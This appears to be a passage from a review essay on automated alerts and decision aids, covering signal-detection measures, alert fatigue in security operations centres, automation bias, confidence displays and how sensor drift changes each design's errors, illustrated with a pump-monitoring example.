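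The students had a d′ of about 1.8 when working alone. The better aid had a d′ of 2.6, and students who used it reached 2.5 if they learned after each decision whether they had been right. Without that feedback they reached only 2.0, which was not significantly better than working alone. The poorer aid had a d′ of about 1.05 and lowered the students' d′ to 1.6, with or without feedback.

Wiczorek and Meyer concluded that students gave the poorer aid too much weight and should have ignored it, but their results suggest another explanation. Under the two-threshold model from the previous section, a student with a d′ of 1.8 should lower the threshold by about 0.47 after a red cue from this aid and raise it by the same amount after a green one. On average, students lowered it by about 0.55 after red and raised it by about 0.35 after green. Those shifts should have raised d′ to about 2.0, so most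 of the loss must have had another cause. The students may have looked less carefully once they had help. They may also have been tired, because they all worked alone for 60 trials before doing 200 with the aid.

### Is there a minimum useful accuracy?

A widely cited estimate is that an aid must be right about 70% of the time to do more good than harm. Wickens and Dixon derived it in 2007 from 35 comparisons in 16 studies. According to Rein and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison by whether people did significantly better with the aid, significantly worse, or neither. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's accuracy, the share of all cases it got right. The line crossed zero at 70% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

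Rein and colleagues retested the estimate because the FAA needed a standard for Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft may come too close. They dropped studies without a proper unaided comparison, added three others, and analyzed the size of each effect rather than whether it was statistically significant. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave a crossing point of 65% accuracy, close to the original estimate. But the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, and accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in benefit.

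The crossing point also could not have been estimated without two of the 12 studies, the only ones that found an aid made performance worse. The same research group ran both, using similar flying tasks, and measured performance on a task that was not the participants' main one. By contrast, people in a visual search experiment performed much better with an aid that was right only 67% of the time.

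Theory also gives reason to doubt that one figure applies everywhere. Any aid with independent errors and a d′ above zero adds some information if people use it ideally, so a crossing point reflects how people use aids. It should also depend on the user's skill. The students in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment were right about 81% of the time working alone, and someone who was right only 55% of the time would have had more to gain from the same 70% aid.

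For rare events, a standard based on overall accuracy is nearly useless. The pump software is right about 98% of readings, far above 70%, even though 96% of its alerts are false. Software that never alerted would be right about 99.9% of them. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with Conflict Probe, which passed their 65% standard when they counted every pair of aircraft for which it correctly gave no alert, but failed when they counted none of those pairs. They considered precision more meaningful to controllers, but found no reliable link between precision and benefit. Where they could calculate precision, it was never below 23%, so their data provide little evidence about a system whose alerts are right 4% of the time.

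### Fatigue or a reasonable adjustment?

People who face many false alarms respond more slowly and less often. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect or alert fatigue. These terms imply a failing in the person, but ignoring a poor alarm can be sensible. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma for security staff: acting on every signal is expensive when real intruders are rare, but ignoring them all makes the system useless.

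Whether an alert deserves a response depends on its probability of being real and on the costs of the two errors. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use the standard rule for security alerts, which is to investigate when

probability of a real event ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, any alert with at least a 9% chance of being real is worth investigating. The average pump alert has a 4.3% chance, so checking it is worthwhile if a missed fault costs more than about 22 times as much as a wasted check. The plant's threshold of 2.05 implies that a missed fault costs about 275 times as much, so the plant should want every alert checked. The technicians may still disagree, because wasted checks take up their time while the plant pays for missed faults.

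If all alerts look alike and there is time to check them, the rule implies checking all of them or none. People often respond instead to about the same share of alarms as turn out to be true, which is called probability matching. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described it in a 1995 experiment on alarms. Technicians who matched a precision of 4.3% would check nine alerts a day and find a real fault once every two or three days. No ratio of costs makes that the best policy. Responding to only some alerts makes sense when people have other evidence to choose by, such as the sound of the pump, or lack the time to check everything.

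Rare events also make people worse at searching when no alarm is involved. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target among other items. They missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. One cause is that people demand more evidence before they report something rare, as they should according to the formula for the best threshold in the previous section. Another is that they give up sooner, making fewer eye movements and more often failing to look at the target.

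These two causes suggest how to tell a reasonable adjustment from fatigue. An adjustment moves a person's threshold but leaves d′ unchanged, while fatigue or inattention lowers d′. Fatigue should also grow with hours worked and alerts handled, even if precision stays the same. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, use a similar idea in their definition, which includes the fall in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift. However, their evidence for that fall is analysts' impressions and practitioners' reports, which cannot separate fatigue from a reasonable adjustment.

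People who reasonably stop checking alerts will not notice if the alerts improve, and attackers can exploit the habit. Axelsson repeats advice from a 1948 source that an intruder should tackle an ordinary electronic alarm while the building is in normal use, because the staff are then used to false alarms and more likely to dismiss a real one.

### Security operations centres

A security operations centre watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Junior analysts sort the alerts, and more senior ones investigate those that look serious. According to practitioner reports cited by Ndichu and colleagues, large organisations collect tens to hundreds of billions of events a day and run hundreds to thousands of detection rules, which produce about as many alerts per shift. In one large centre, researchers could link only about 0.01% of daily alerts to true attacks, which is 1/200 of the 2%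 at which Axelsson expected people to stop caring.

Checking a single alert might still be worthwhile. Ndichu and colleagues quote an industry estimate that the average data breach costs $4.88 million. If every real alert signaled a breach of that size, and checking the alert would prevent it, a check would be worth up to $488 even when only one alert in 10,000 is real. The true value is lower because many attacks would fail anyway, but the calculation suggests that the number of alerts is a bigger problem for analysts than the low value of each one. To cope, analysts write rules that suppress whole classes of alerts, skim by severity, or rely too heavily on the severity scores that their tools assign, and each of these habits leaves gaps that a skilled attacker can use.

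The survey by Ndichu and colleagues covers 87 core studies of software that handles alerts after a detector has raised them. They sort this software into four kinds:

- filters, which remove alerts that are probably harmless before an analyst sees them;
- ranking systems, which put the remaining alerts in order;
- correlation systems, which group alerts that may belong to the same attack;
- language models, which summarise incidents and draft responses.

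In tests on real company data, one filtering system cut false alarms by 53%. Another, DeepCASE, reduced analysts' workload by about 90% by grouping similar sequences of events so that an analyst can label a whole group at once. Such filters save a lot of labour, but precision can remain low when real attacks are rare. If one alert in 10,000 is real and a filter removes 90% of the alerts without losing any attacks, 999 of every 1,000 that remain are still false.

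A filter also turns an alerting system into one that makes some decisions, because it closes most cases without review and analysts receive alerts only for the rest. Designers usually aim to suppress as many alerts as possible while losing fewer than 2% of the malicious ones. An attacker who understands the filter may be able to make an attack look harmless, and Ndichu and colleagues found that studies of filters in real use seldom report any defence against this.

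Ranking alerts in these centres has the same problem as in the pump example. The survey finds broad agreement that severity alone is a poor guide, and that a ranking should also reflect the importance of the machine, its past behaviour and outside reports about current threats. An organisation without an accurate list of its machines will therefore gain little from an advanced ranking system.

Another way to reduce false alarms is correlation, which groups related alerts and treats them as one case. A single attack may trigger one alert for a suspicious email, another for an unusual login and a third for a large file transfer. Each event might be harmless by itself, but the sequence is much less likely to be. Grouping can also turn hundreds of alerts into one incident to investigate. However, most of the representative correlation studies tested their methods on public benchmarks or simulated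 attacks, and few reported whether analysts saved time.

The whole field has the same weakness. Only a small minority of the core studies tested their software in a working centre, and many of the rest used data that may not resemble a working centre's. Some of the survey's authors also wrote several of the filtering studies, although colleagues graded that evidence. The survey supports using such software to reduce workload, but provides much less evidence about how many attacks the software and analysts together miss.

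### Ranked lists in place of alerts

*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how a public-health team replaced threshold alerts altogether. The team works at Delphi, a Carnegie Mellon University group that publishes data on cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Its reviewers look for outbreaks and reporting errors in up to five million data points a day. The team first tried alerts for values far from their recent average, which produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. The reviewers gave up on the alerts and went back to inspecting charts by hand, guided by intuition and the news, but they missed important events, especially in small regions.

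Joshi and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the threshold itself, because the alerts did not distinguish small deviations from huge ones. When a day's alerts were dull, the reviewers could not tell whether the day had been calm or the thresholds were badly set. Retuning millions of thresholds as the data changed was impractical.

The new system scores each data point by how far it is from what reviewers would expect, and lists the data streams with the highest scores first. Reviewers start at the top and stop when the entries no longer seem worth their time. For each entry, they can see a chart, a map, and figures for neighbouring and larger regions, and they record the type of event and how serious it is. The team later added filters, maps of where high scores cluster, and a display of how scores changed as data providers revised their figures.

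The team evaluated the system over three months of normal work, using preregistered measures. Reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as they had by hand, and up to 49 per session instead of one or two. They were also about five times as fast as with a bare ranked list that the team had tried earlier. These ratios suggest that ranking alone made reviewers roughly ten times as fast as working by hand, and that the better display accounted for the rest.

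However, the 54-fold gain comes from comparing ranking with manual inspection. The paper calls the old method an alerting system, but the reviewers had already abandoned the alerts by then. There were only three reviewers, and some of them had helped to design the system. Recording more events does not necessarily mean finding more of the important ones, and nobody had an independent list of events to check against. With the ranking, the reviewers made no later corrections to their records, compared with at least three over a similar period with the bare list, which is mild evidence that working faster did not make them less accurate.

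A ranked list suits work that somebody does every day at a regular time. It is a poor replacement for an alarm when the event is urgent, because people see it only when they open it. If a pump starts to fail at three in the morning, it will be at the top of the list, but nobody will see it until the technicians arrive at eight.

### Prompts that people can ask for

Delphi's reviewers could choose how much of the list to read. Kunar tested a similar choice, whether to see a prompt, in an experiment on detecting cancer. Nineteen students examined 1,000 breast X-rays in each of two conditions, and a tenth of the images contained a tumour. The prompts were red boxes around suspicious areas, and 60 of the 305 boxes marked a tumour, a precision of about 20%. In one condition, the boxes appeared automatically with the image. In the other, students answered first and could then ask to see whether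 there was a box.

Kunar found that the students asked for prompts on only 34% of trials, and not significantly more often when a tumour was present. With prompts on request, they missed 32% of tumours, compared with 26% when the prompts were automatic, but raised false alarms on 17% of healthy images instead of 30%. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished tumour images from healthy ones, was the same in both conditions, so letting people choose had reduced false alarms at the expense of more misses, much as a higher threshold would.

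In a second experiment, another 20 students always saw the prompts, but only after giving a first answer. They missed 21% of tumours, compared with 29% when the prompts appeared straight away, and raised no more false alarms. Nearly all of the improvement came from images in which the box marked the wrong place. When the box was correct, students who had already answered missed more tumours (11% rather than 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their minds. The overall gain is somewhat puzzling because d′ again did not differ between the conditions, and Kunar calls for further research to explain it.

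The students had no medical training, and tumours were at least ten times as common as in real screening, where fewer than 1% of images show one. Prompts would have far lower precision in real screening, and readers might ask for them even less often. For a routine task in which someone examines every case anyway, the results support showing the alert after the person has made a first judgement. A technician with hundreds of pumps cannot work this way, because they look at most pumps only in response to an alert.

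## What happens when the system recommends the wrong action?

A technician who receives a false alert wastes time checking a healthy pump. A mistaken recommendation to shut the pump down does no more harm than that if the technician checks first, but a technician who follows it immediately stops a healthy pump. If an alert and a recommendation share one threshold, they carry the same information, so any difference in the harm they do must come from how people respond. Three experiments tested this with aids that were sometimes wrong, giving some people information about a situation and others a recommended response.

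### Information or instructions

Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave participants in an aircraft identification task an imperfect aid that provided either status information about an aircraft or a recommendation. The aid improved performance when it was right, but when it was wrong, performance fell more for participants who received recommendations than for those who received only status information.

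Sarter and Schroeder (2001) ran a more realistic test with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Ice can form on the wings or on the tailplane, the small wing at the tail, and the two call for nearly opposite responses. A pilot should lower the nose if the iced wings are stalling but raise it if the tailplane is. Nine pilots flew without an aid, nine had a status display that identified the type of icing, and nine had a command display that also recommended a response. Sarter and Schroeder varied whether the aid was right, whether the icing was of a familiar kind, when it began and whether the autopilot was on.

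Both displays helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots using them performed worse than pilots without an aid. The loss was larger with commands and in unfamiliar icing. According to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, this happened mainly because pilots followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The unaided pilots did better with the same physical cues.

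Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared four aids in a simulated military command task, in which 18 participants decided which of their units should engage which target. One aid only organised the information. The other three gave increasingly specific advice, up to a single best choice. The aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in another. All four improved performance when they were right. When they were wrong, decisions were less accurate than without an aid, and the aid that recommended a single choice reduced accuracy the most. Wrong advice was more harmful than wrong information when the aids were right 80% of the time, but at 60%, wrong information was harmful too.

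The status display in the icing experiment gave pilots a diagnosis by telling them which surface had iced up. A bare ice warning would have left pilots to work that out, and could not have named the wrong surface. The experiment therefore compares a diagnosis with a diagnosis plus a recommendation. A bare alert would presumably help less when right and mislead less when wrong, but Sarter and Schroeder did not test one.

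Whether a recommendation is worth adding depends on how often the aid is right. Suppose it raises the share of correct responses by G when the aid is right and lowers it by L when the aid is wrong, compared with showing the diagnosis alone. If the aid is right with probability r, the recommendation helps on average when

r × G > (1 − r) × L, or r > L / (G + L)

If a correct recommendation gains 5 percentage points and a wrong one loses 20, the aid must be right more than 80% of the time to help on average. At 90% accuracy, it adds an average of 2.5 points. If conditions change and accuracy falls to 70%, it subtracts an average of 2.5 points. The comparison should also count the harm done by each error, since a wrong response near the ground can be far worse than a slow one.

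### Automation bias

Automation bias, a term that Manzey and colleagues trace to Mosier and Skitka (1996), is a tendency to follow automated advice without checking it against other evidence. It can lead to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. An alert that recommends no action can cause few commission errors beyond an unnecessary check, but a technician who assumes that no alert means no problem can still make omission errors.

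A good aid improves its users' decisions on average but worsens them on the cases it gets wrong, even for someone who uses it perfectly. Doing worse than unaided people on those cases therefore does not prove bias. In Meyer and Kuchar's worked example, the aid lowers an ideal user's overall false-alarm rate but raises it from 58% to 79% on the harmless cases that the aid wrongly flags. To demonstrate bias, an experimenter has to show that people gave the advice more weight than it deserved or skipped checks they should have made.

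Manzey's group in Berlin used a task that records such checks. Participants oversee a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, which can develop nine kinds of fault. When a fault occurs, a warning light comes on and an aid gives a diagnosis. The readings needed to check the diagnosis stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each then remains visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough to verify most diagnoses.

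In two earlier studies with this task, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid, most of them without checking it properly. Only a minority of those who looked at all the necessary readings made the error, so most errors seem to have come from incomplete checking and fewer from weighing the evidence badly. Participants who had never seen the aid fail during training checked less than those who had.

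Manzey and colleagues then tested whether people check less when the aid does more. They assigned 56 engineering students to work without an aid or with one of three. The simplest aid gave a diagnosis, the next also listed the actions to take, and the most automated carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. The aids improved performance and reduced workload, and the benefits depended on how much the aid did. But automation bias appeared with all three aids and did not depend on the degree of automation.

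This result seems to conflict with the icing experiment, where command displays did more harm than status displays, possibly because the wrong diagnosis caused most of the harm in the capsule. All three aids named a fault, and a student who accepted the wrong fault would choose the wrong repair with or without a list of actions. The pilots had to respond quickly, but those with only a status display still had to decide how to use the controls, which may have given some of them a chance to notice that the diagnosis was wrong.

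In an older study using a version of the capsule task, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the participant vetoed them. Participants with the more automated aid even spent longer checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues point out, however, that this aid gave people a fixed interval in which to object, so time pressure differed between the two groups, and that practice also strongly affected the results.

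In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues looked at how people come to follow wrong advice. They identified three routes:

- failing to look at all the relevant readings;
- seeing a reading that contradicts the aid and deciding to trust the aid anyway;
- looking at the contradictory reading without taking it in.

Putting the raw data on the screen addresses the first route but not the other two. The effort of checking also matters. If a technician must walk across the plant to verify a recommendation, displaying it clearly in the control room does little to reduce that effort.

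In the second experiment, people also changed their behaviour more after seeing the aid fail than after a run of correct advice. But people may use a good aid for a long time before they see it fail. An aid that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting its first 20 recommendations right. A wrong recommendation usually looks like a right one, so users who have never experienced an error have no visible reason to doubt it. Trainers can give users that experience by including failures in practice sessions.

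### The trade-off between routine work and breakdowns

Automation can give wrong advice, but it can also stop working altogether. Many researchers expect more automation to help people while it works but leave them less prepared when it stops, because people lose track of the situation and get less practice. These researchers call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested it in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems once by degree of automation and once by performance, treating two systems as tied on performance if the difference was not statistically significant. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is +1 if performance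 improves with every step up in automation, −1 if it worsens with every step, and 0 if there is no consistent direction. If the most automated of three systems performed best and the other two tied, tau would be 0.82. They then averaged the taus across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | +0.509 |
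| Performance on the main task after a breakdown | 9 | −0.337 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.242 |
| Situation awareness (how well participants knew what was going on) | 11 | −0.294 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance, lower workload, poorer awareness and poorer performance after a breakdown. The routine benefit is well supported, but the loss after a breakdown is less certain. Five of the nine experiments showed this loss, and the average had a p-value of 0.03 in a one-sided test, which checks only for harm. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. Because the method uses only ranks, it can't distinguish a small loss from a disastrous one, so the two rank correlations don't show whether the benefit outweighs the loss.

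Onnasch and colleagues also examined the six experiments in which one system helped analyze information and another also selected actions. In these experiments, the average tau was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. They concluded that harm is most likely once automation moves from analyzing information to selecting actions, and suggested that people who choose actions themselves stay better informed about the situation.

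That conclusion supports alerting over direct decision support, but it rests on little evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three Berlin researchers ran both. In one of them, the space-capsule experiment described above, students had trouble taking over if their aid had carried out the actions, but not if it had only recommended them. The trouble in that experiment therefore began when automation moved from recommending actions to carrying them out, one step later than the meta-analysis suggests.

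A breakdown is also easier to notice than wrong advice. If the pump software crashes, the screen goes blank and the technicians know that they must inspect the pumps themselves, although they may no longer know how or remember which pumps were giving trouble. If the software recommends shutting down the wrong pump, the technicians first have to notice that something is wrong. Practicing without the software prepares them for a crash, but won't necessarily make them suspicious of a wrong recommendation.

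The −0.337 in the table covers only complete breakdowns. Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice as evidence of poor situation awareness, along with quiz-like measures of what participants knew. The meta-analysis included only the icing experiment's gain in routine performance, although its most important finding was the loss in performance when the aid was wrong.

### Do the results hold for experts?

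Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about complex workplaces. Only four of its 18 experiments used participants other than students, and in one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance both in routine work and after a breakdown, and it found no significant effect of automation on either.

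In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack prediction in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with computer support that ranged from none to a high degree of automation. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of what was predicted. The predicted effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

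Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested the prediction. Their most important objection is that the fault was in a valve of the plant's pressure relief system, while the system that guided the crews kept working. An aid that continues to give correct guidance during a plant fault should help the crew, and a more capable aid might help more. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the aid itself to stop working, suggest a wrong step, or fail to report something important.

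Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measurements. Jamieson and Skraaning assessed situation awareness by asking operators how important various readings were, but Wickens and colleagues argue that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. It also had only eight crews, so a simple comparison of two conditions would reliably detect only very large differences, of more than one standard deviation. The operators' own ratings of how far automation left them out of the loop did fit the lumberjack prediction.

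The reply is persuasive on the nuclear experiment, which shows that more support did not noticeably harm skilled crews facing a plant fault while the support kept working. The experiment does not show how those crews would have handled bad guidance. Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint about the evidence as a whole is stronger. Wickens and colleagues accept that there were few studies of real operators, and say it is an open question whether the effect extends to complex workplaces. There is some evidence on how professionals respond to wrong advice, though, because the participants in the icing experiment were pilots, and that evidence does not depend on the lumberjack effect.

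### What counts as a failure of automation?

The two sides disagreed partly because they meant different things by failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) argues that definitions of failure can be too narrow or too broad to help predict how people respond. It reviews three aviation events that do not fit the narrow definition and proposes a classification that covers more than the sudden loss of a function. The classification includes systemic failures, such as automation that works as intended but in conditions it was not designed for, or that keeps running without detecting that a component has failed. In the pump example, the software recommends a shutdown because a contractor changed the sensor mounts. An engineer might say the software has not failed because it followed its program correctly, but the technician who stops a healthy pump would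 disagree.

Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) responded with a complementary classification in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, based on an established scheme that separates skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based human behaviour. Another response, *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on what the interface conveys. On this view, a pilot needs to understand what the automation is doing both when it breaks and when it works as designed but still leads to an unsafe situation.

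How engineers define failure affects which systems pass their tests. An engineer who counts only breakdowns as failures will test an aid by switching it off in a simulator and seeing how well people take over. That test cannot detect the danger Sarter and Schroeder found, because their aid never stopped working. In the same exchange, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed experiments on automated driving and found only two that used a systemic failure. Many of the others used similar scenarios in which drivers had to take over.

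In experiments with wrong advice, researchers often make the aid err at random, so participants can learn how often it is wrong but not when. At work, errors tend to cluster in particular conditions, and an experienced operator may learn to be wary of the aid in those conditions. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how often experts follow bad advice in conditions they know well. Experts have no such experience in unfamiliar conditions, and the pilots lost most in unfamiliar icing.

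### Showing how confident the system is

If people cannot tell good advice from bad, the system could display its confidence in each recommendation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural-network aid helped them detect and handle icing. All the pilots knew how reliable the aid was overall, and half also saw a continually updated display of its current confidence.

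Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls due to icing, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working. The reversals suggest how the display may have helped. When a pilot follows a recommendation and feels the aircraft getting worse, the response may need more time or it may have been wrong. If the display shows low or falling confidence, the response is more likely to have been wrong.

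A more recent experiment found no benefit from showing an aid's confidence. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 56 psychology students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions. An aid recommended a course, and half of the students also saw its confidence as a percentage. Those who saw it followed 76.2% of the correct recommendations to turn, compared with 74.5% for the others. They followed 60.6% of the wrong ones, compared with 51.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the display did not make students' manoeuvres safer or change how much they trusted the aid.

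The confidence figures may explain why. The aid recommended a turn 32 times, and Pharmer and colleagues set it to have lower confidence and be wrong more often in harder situations.

| Difficulty | Recommendations to turn | Share that were correct | Confidence shown | Share that students followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 100% | 75–80% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| High | 12 | 58% | 65–69% | 64% |

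The aid's accuracy ranged from 58% to 100%, but its stated confidence ranged only from 65% to 80%. A student who trusted the stated confidence would have had little reason to treat hard cases differently from easy ones. Even in the hardest cases, the aid was right 58% of the time, so a student choosing between left and right should still have followed it unless their own judgement was more accurate. An accurate display would therefore have changed the best decision only for students who were better than the aid at hard cases.

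Students also followed the aid less in hard situations, whether or not they saw its confidence. Pharmer and colleagues had expected people to rely on the aid more when the task was difficult. They suggest that students noticed its errors on hard problems and lost trust, and perhaps overestimated their own ability. The confidence number added little because it mostly reflected difficulty, which students were already reacting to.

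Another result makes this experiment hard to interpret. Students who followed wrong recommendations passed the other ship at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels, while those who rejected them passed at about 21, so following the "wrong" advice was apparently much safer. The aid's recommendations also depended on efficiency and the rules of navigation, so its worse option was not necessarily the more dangerous one, but the size of the gap is still surprising. The experiment is better evidence on whether people notice a confidence display than on whether such a display prevents accidents.

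Another difference is that the pilots could feel the aircraft respond and change course, whereas students in the ship task could not alter a turn once they had chosen it. If confidence displays work mainly by helping people abandon a failing response, they will do little for irreversible decisions.

### Explaining the recommendation

The system can give its reasons instead of a confidence figure. Pharmer and colleagues tested a simple form of this in an earlier experiment with 72 students. The collision-avoidance rules the students had learned favoured turning right to pass behind the other ship, but the aid sometimes recommended a left turn because it rated that as safer. The researchers told the students beforehand that the aid took the rules into account. The students followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48% in a previous study without this explanation.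 They followed 68% of its wrong recommendations, down from 85%.

These figures suggest that the explanation helped students follow good advice and reject bad advice, but the comparison is weak. The two studies used different participants and different algorithms, and the previous aid did not consider the rules. Each student received only four wrong recommendations. The paper also gives a second figure for left turns in the previous study, 63%, which would mean that compliance did not rise. Its discussion of the experiment reports an improvement in safety, but its general discussion reports none.

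In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) asked 128 people recruited online to find which of six ships was reacting to their own ship's movements, either by hunting it or by shadowing it. An aid highlighted the most likely suspect, and half of the participants also saw an explanation for each choice. The aid made people faster and more accurate, though they still did less well than they could have. The explanations had little effect on any aspect of performance.

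Most of the research is more favourable to explanations. Patton and colleagues cite two reviews and a meta-analysis in which explanations usually improved how well people and automation performed together. The meta-analysis, by Sargent and colleagues (2023), found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, according to Pharmer and colleagues. These averages may not apply to every kind of transparency it covered, which included raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how the algorithm works. Patton and colleagues suggest that explanations may fail because people do not read them, especially in demanding tasks where reading distracts from the data.

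An explanation also has to include something a person can check. Telling students that an aid considers the rules of navigation doesn't help them distinguish its good recommendations from its bad ones, because it applies equally to both. In the pump example, a technician can't check "93% confident". The message "Vibration on all pumps has been higher since Tuesday" might remind the technician that a contractor replaced the sensor mounts that day. It would help only someone who knew about the contractor and had time to make the connection before the pump stopped.

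## What happens to each design when the data change?

When the contractor replaces the sensor mounts, every reading shifts, but the pumps and the software's threshold stay the same. The table shows how this affects a day's 9,990 healthy and ten failing readings, and what happens if the readings become noisier instead. The last column shows results for the automatic shutdown described earlier, which uses the same score with a threshold of 4.

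| Change in the readings | Hit rate | False alarms per day | Precision | Needless automatic shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 200 | 4.3% | 1 every three days |
| Noise doubles | 74% | 1,520 | 0.5% | 227 a day |
| All drift up by one standard deviation | 99% | 1,460 | 0.7% | 13 a day |
| All drift down by one standard deviation | 61% | 11 | 35% | 1 a year |

Doubling the noise halves d′, from 3.3 to 1.7, so no threshold can restore the old performance. The plant needs better sensors or more readings to average. Drift does not change d′. If every score rises by one, the effect is the same as lowering the threshold by one. The plant can correct this completely by raising the threshold by the same amount, once somebody knows that the readings have shifted.

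### Visible and silent drift

Upward drift is easy to notice because technicians who are used to about 210 alerts a day suddenly get almost 1,500. They will probably complain before the end of the shift.

Downward drift makes the software miss about four failing readings a day instead of one, but it looks like an improvement. The technicians get 17 alerts a day, a third of them correct, and the share of all readings that the software classifies correctly rises from 98.0% to 99.8%. The plant learns of the missed readings only when pumps break, and because pumps break for many reasons, a breakdown is weak evidence of drift.

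The plant's threshold implies that a missed fault is 275 times as harmful as a false alarm. At that ratio, a normal day's errors do as much harm as 475 false alarms. Upward drift raises this to about 1,490 and downward drift to about 1,080. Upward drift is therefore worse per day, but a supervisor is likely to stop it within days, while downward drift could continue for months. Someone who tracks the number of alerts could catch both, as long as they treat a sudden fall as seriously as a sudden rise.

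Downward drift helps in one case, when the technicians can check only 50 alerts a day and pick them at random. After the drift, they can check all 17 alerts, and they find about six failing readings instead of two. The old threshold was too low for the number of staff, and the drift had the same effect as raising it.

A ranked list is less sensitive to drift than an alert with a fixed threshold. If all the readings move together, the order stays the same, and 50 checks from the top still find 7.6 failing readings. If the contractor changes the mounts on only half of the pumps and their readings rise, those pumps crowd the top of the list. The checks then find 6.5 failing readings overall, but they find fewer than half of the failing readings among the other pumps. Ranking gives no protection against noise. If the noise doubles, the 50 checks find only 1.8 failing readings.

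The automatic shutdown has the widest safety margin in normal conditions, but extra noise degrades it most. Doubling the noise multiplies false alarms by about eight and needless shutdowns by about 700. A high threshold is safe only because healthy readings almost never reach it, and extra noise makes them reach it more often.

### Recommendations after the same changes

A program that recommends a shutdown whenever the score passes 2.05 makes the same errors as the alert, and plant staff see the same surge or fall in the number of errors. A program that chooses between actions may not show this sign, because it gives one answer per case both before and after the data change.

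Suppose, once a pump has failed, the software recommends either replacing the bearings or straightening the shaft. It uses one measurement, which averages three standard deviations higher for worn bearings than for bent shafts, and the two faults are equally common. With a cut-off midway between the averages, it recommends the right repair 93% of the time. If it also gives the probability that each recommendation is right, those probabilities average 93% too.

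Suppose the measurement now drifts by one standard deviation. The software recommends the right repair only 84% of the time, but its stated confidence still averages 92%. It makes as many recommendations as before. It now recommends one of the repairs about 65% of the time instead of 50%, but a run of worn bearings would cause the same shift. A technician would have to record which repairs worked to find out that something was wrong.

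This weakens the case for telling users how accurate a system was in testing. *To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance* (2024) points out that users often face data from unknown distributions in practice, and that the system has to advise them anyway. The 93% applies only to the old measurements, and nobody at the plant has a figure for the new ones yet.

A fault missing from the software's records can raise its stated confidence in a wrong diagnosis. Suppose air leaks into a pump and produces a measurement 4.5 standard deviations above the average for worn bearings, far from anything in the records. The software divides 100% probability between the only two faults it covers, worn bearings and a bent shaft. Because the measurement is even further from those for a bent shaft, the software recommends new bearings with a stated confidence above 99.9999%.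 Replacing the bearings doesn't fix the air leak. A program that only compares known faults can't report that none of them fits, but designers can add a separate check for unfamiliar cases.

### Faults that look unusual and faults that don't

An anomaly detector compares each reading with normal operation instead of with past faults, so it can flag a fault that nobody has seen before. It doesn't name the fault, so the technician has to open the pump and look. For the air leak, an inspection is better than a confident recommendation to replace good bearings.

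The chance that an alert catches a new fault depends on how far the fault moves the readings. Suppose a detector watches one measurement and alerts when it is more than 2.33 standard deviations from the healthy average in either direction, which gives a false-alarm rate of 2%. A fault that moves the measurement by five standard deviations triggers an alert 99.6% of the time, but a fault that moves it by one, as the dissolving seals might, does so only about 9% of the time.

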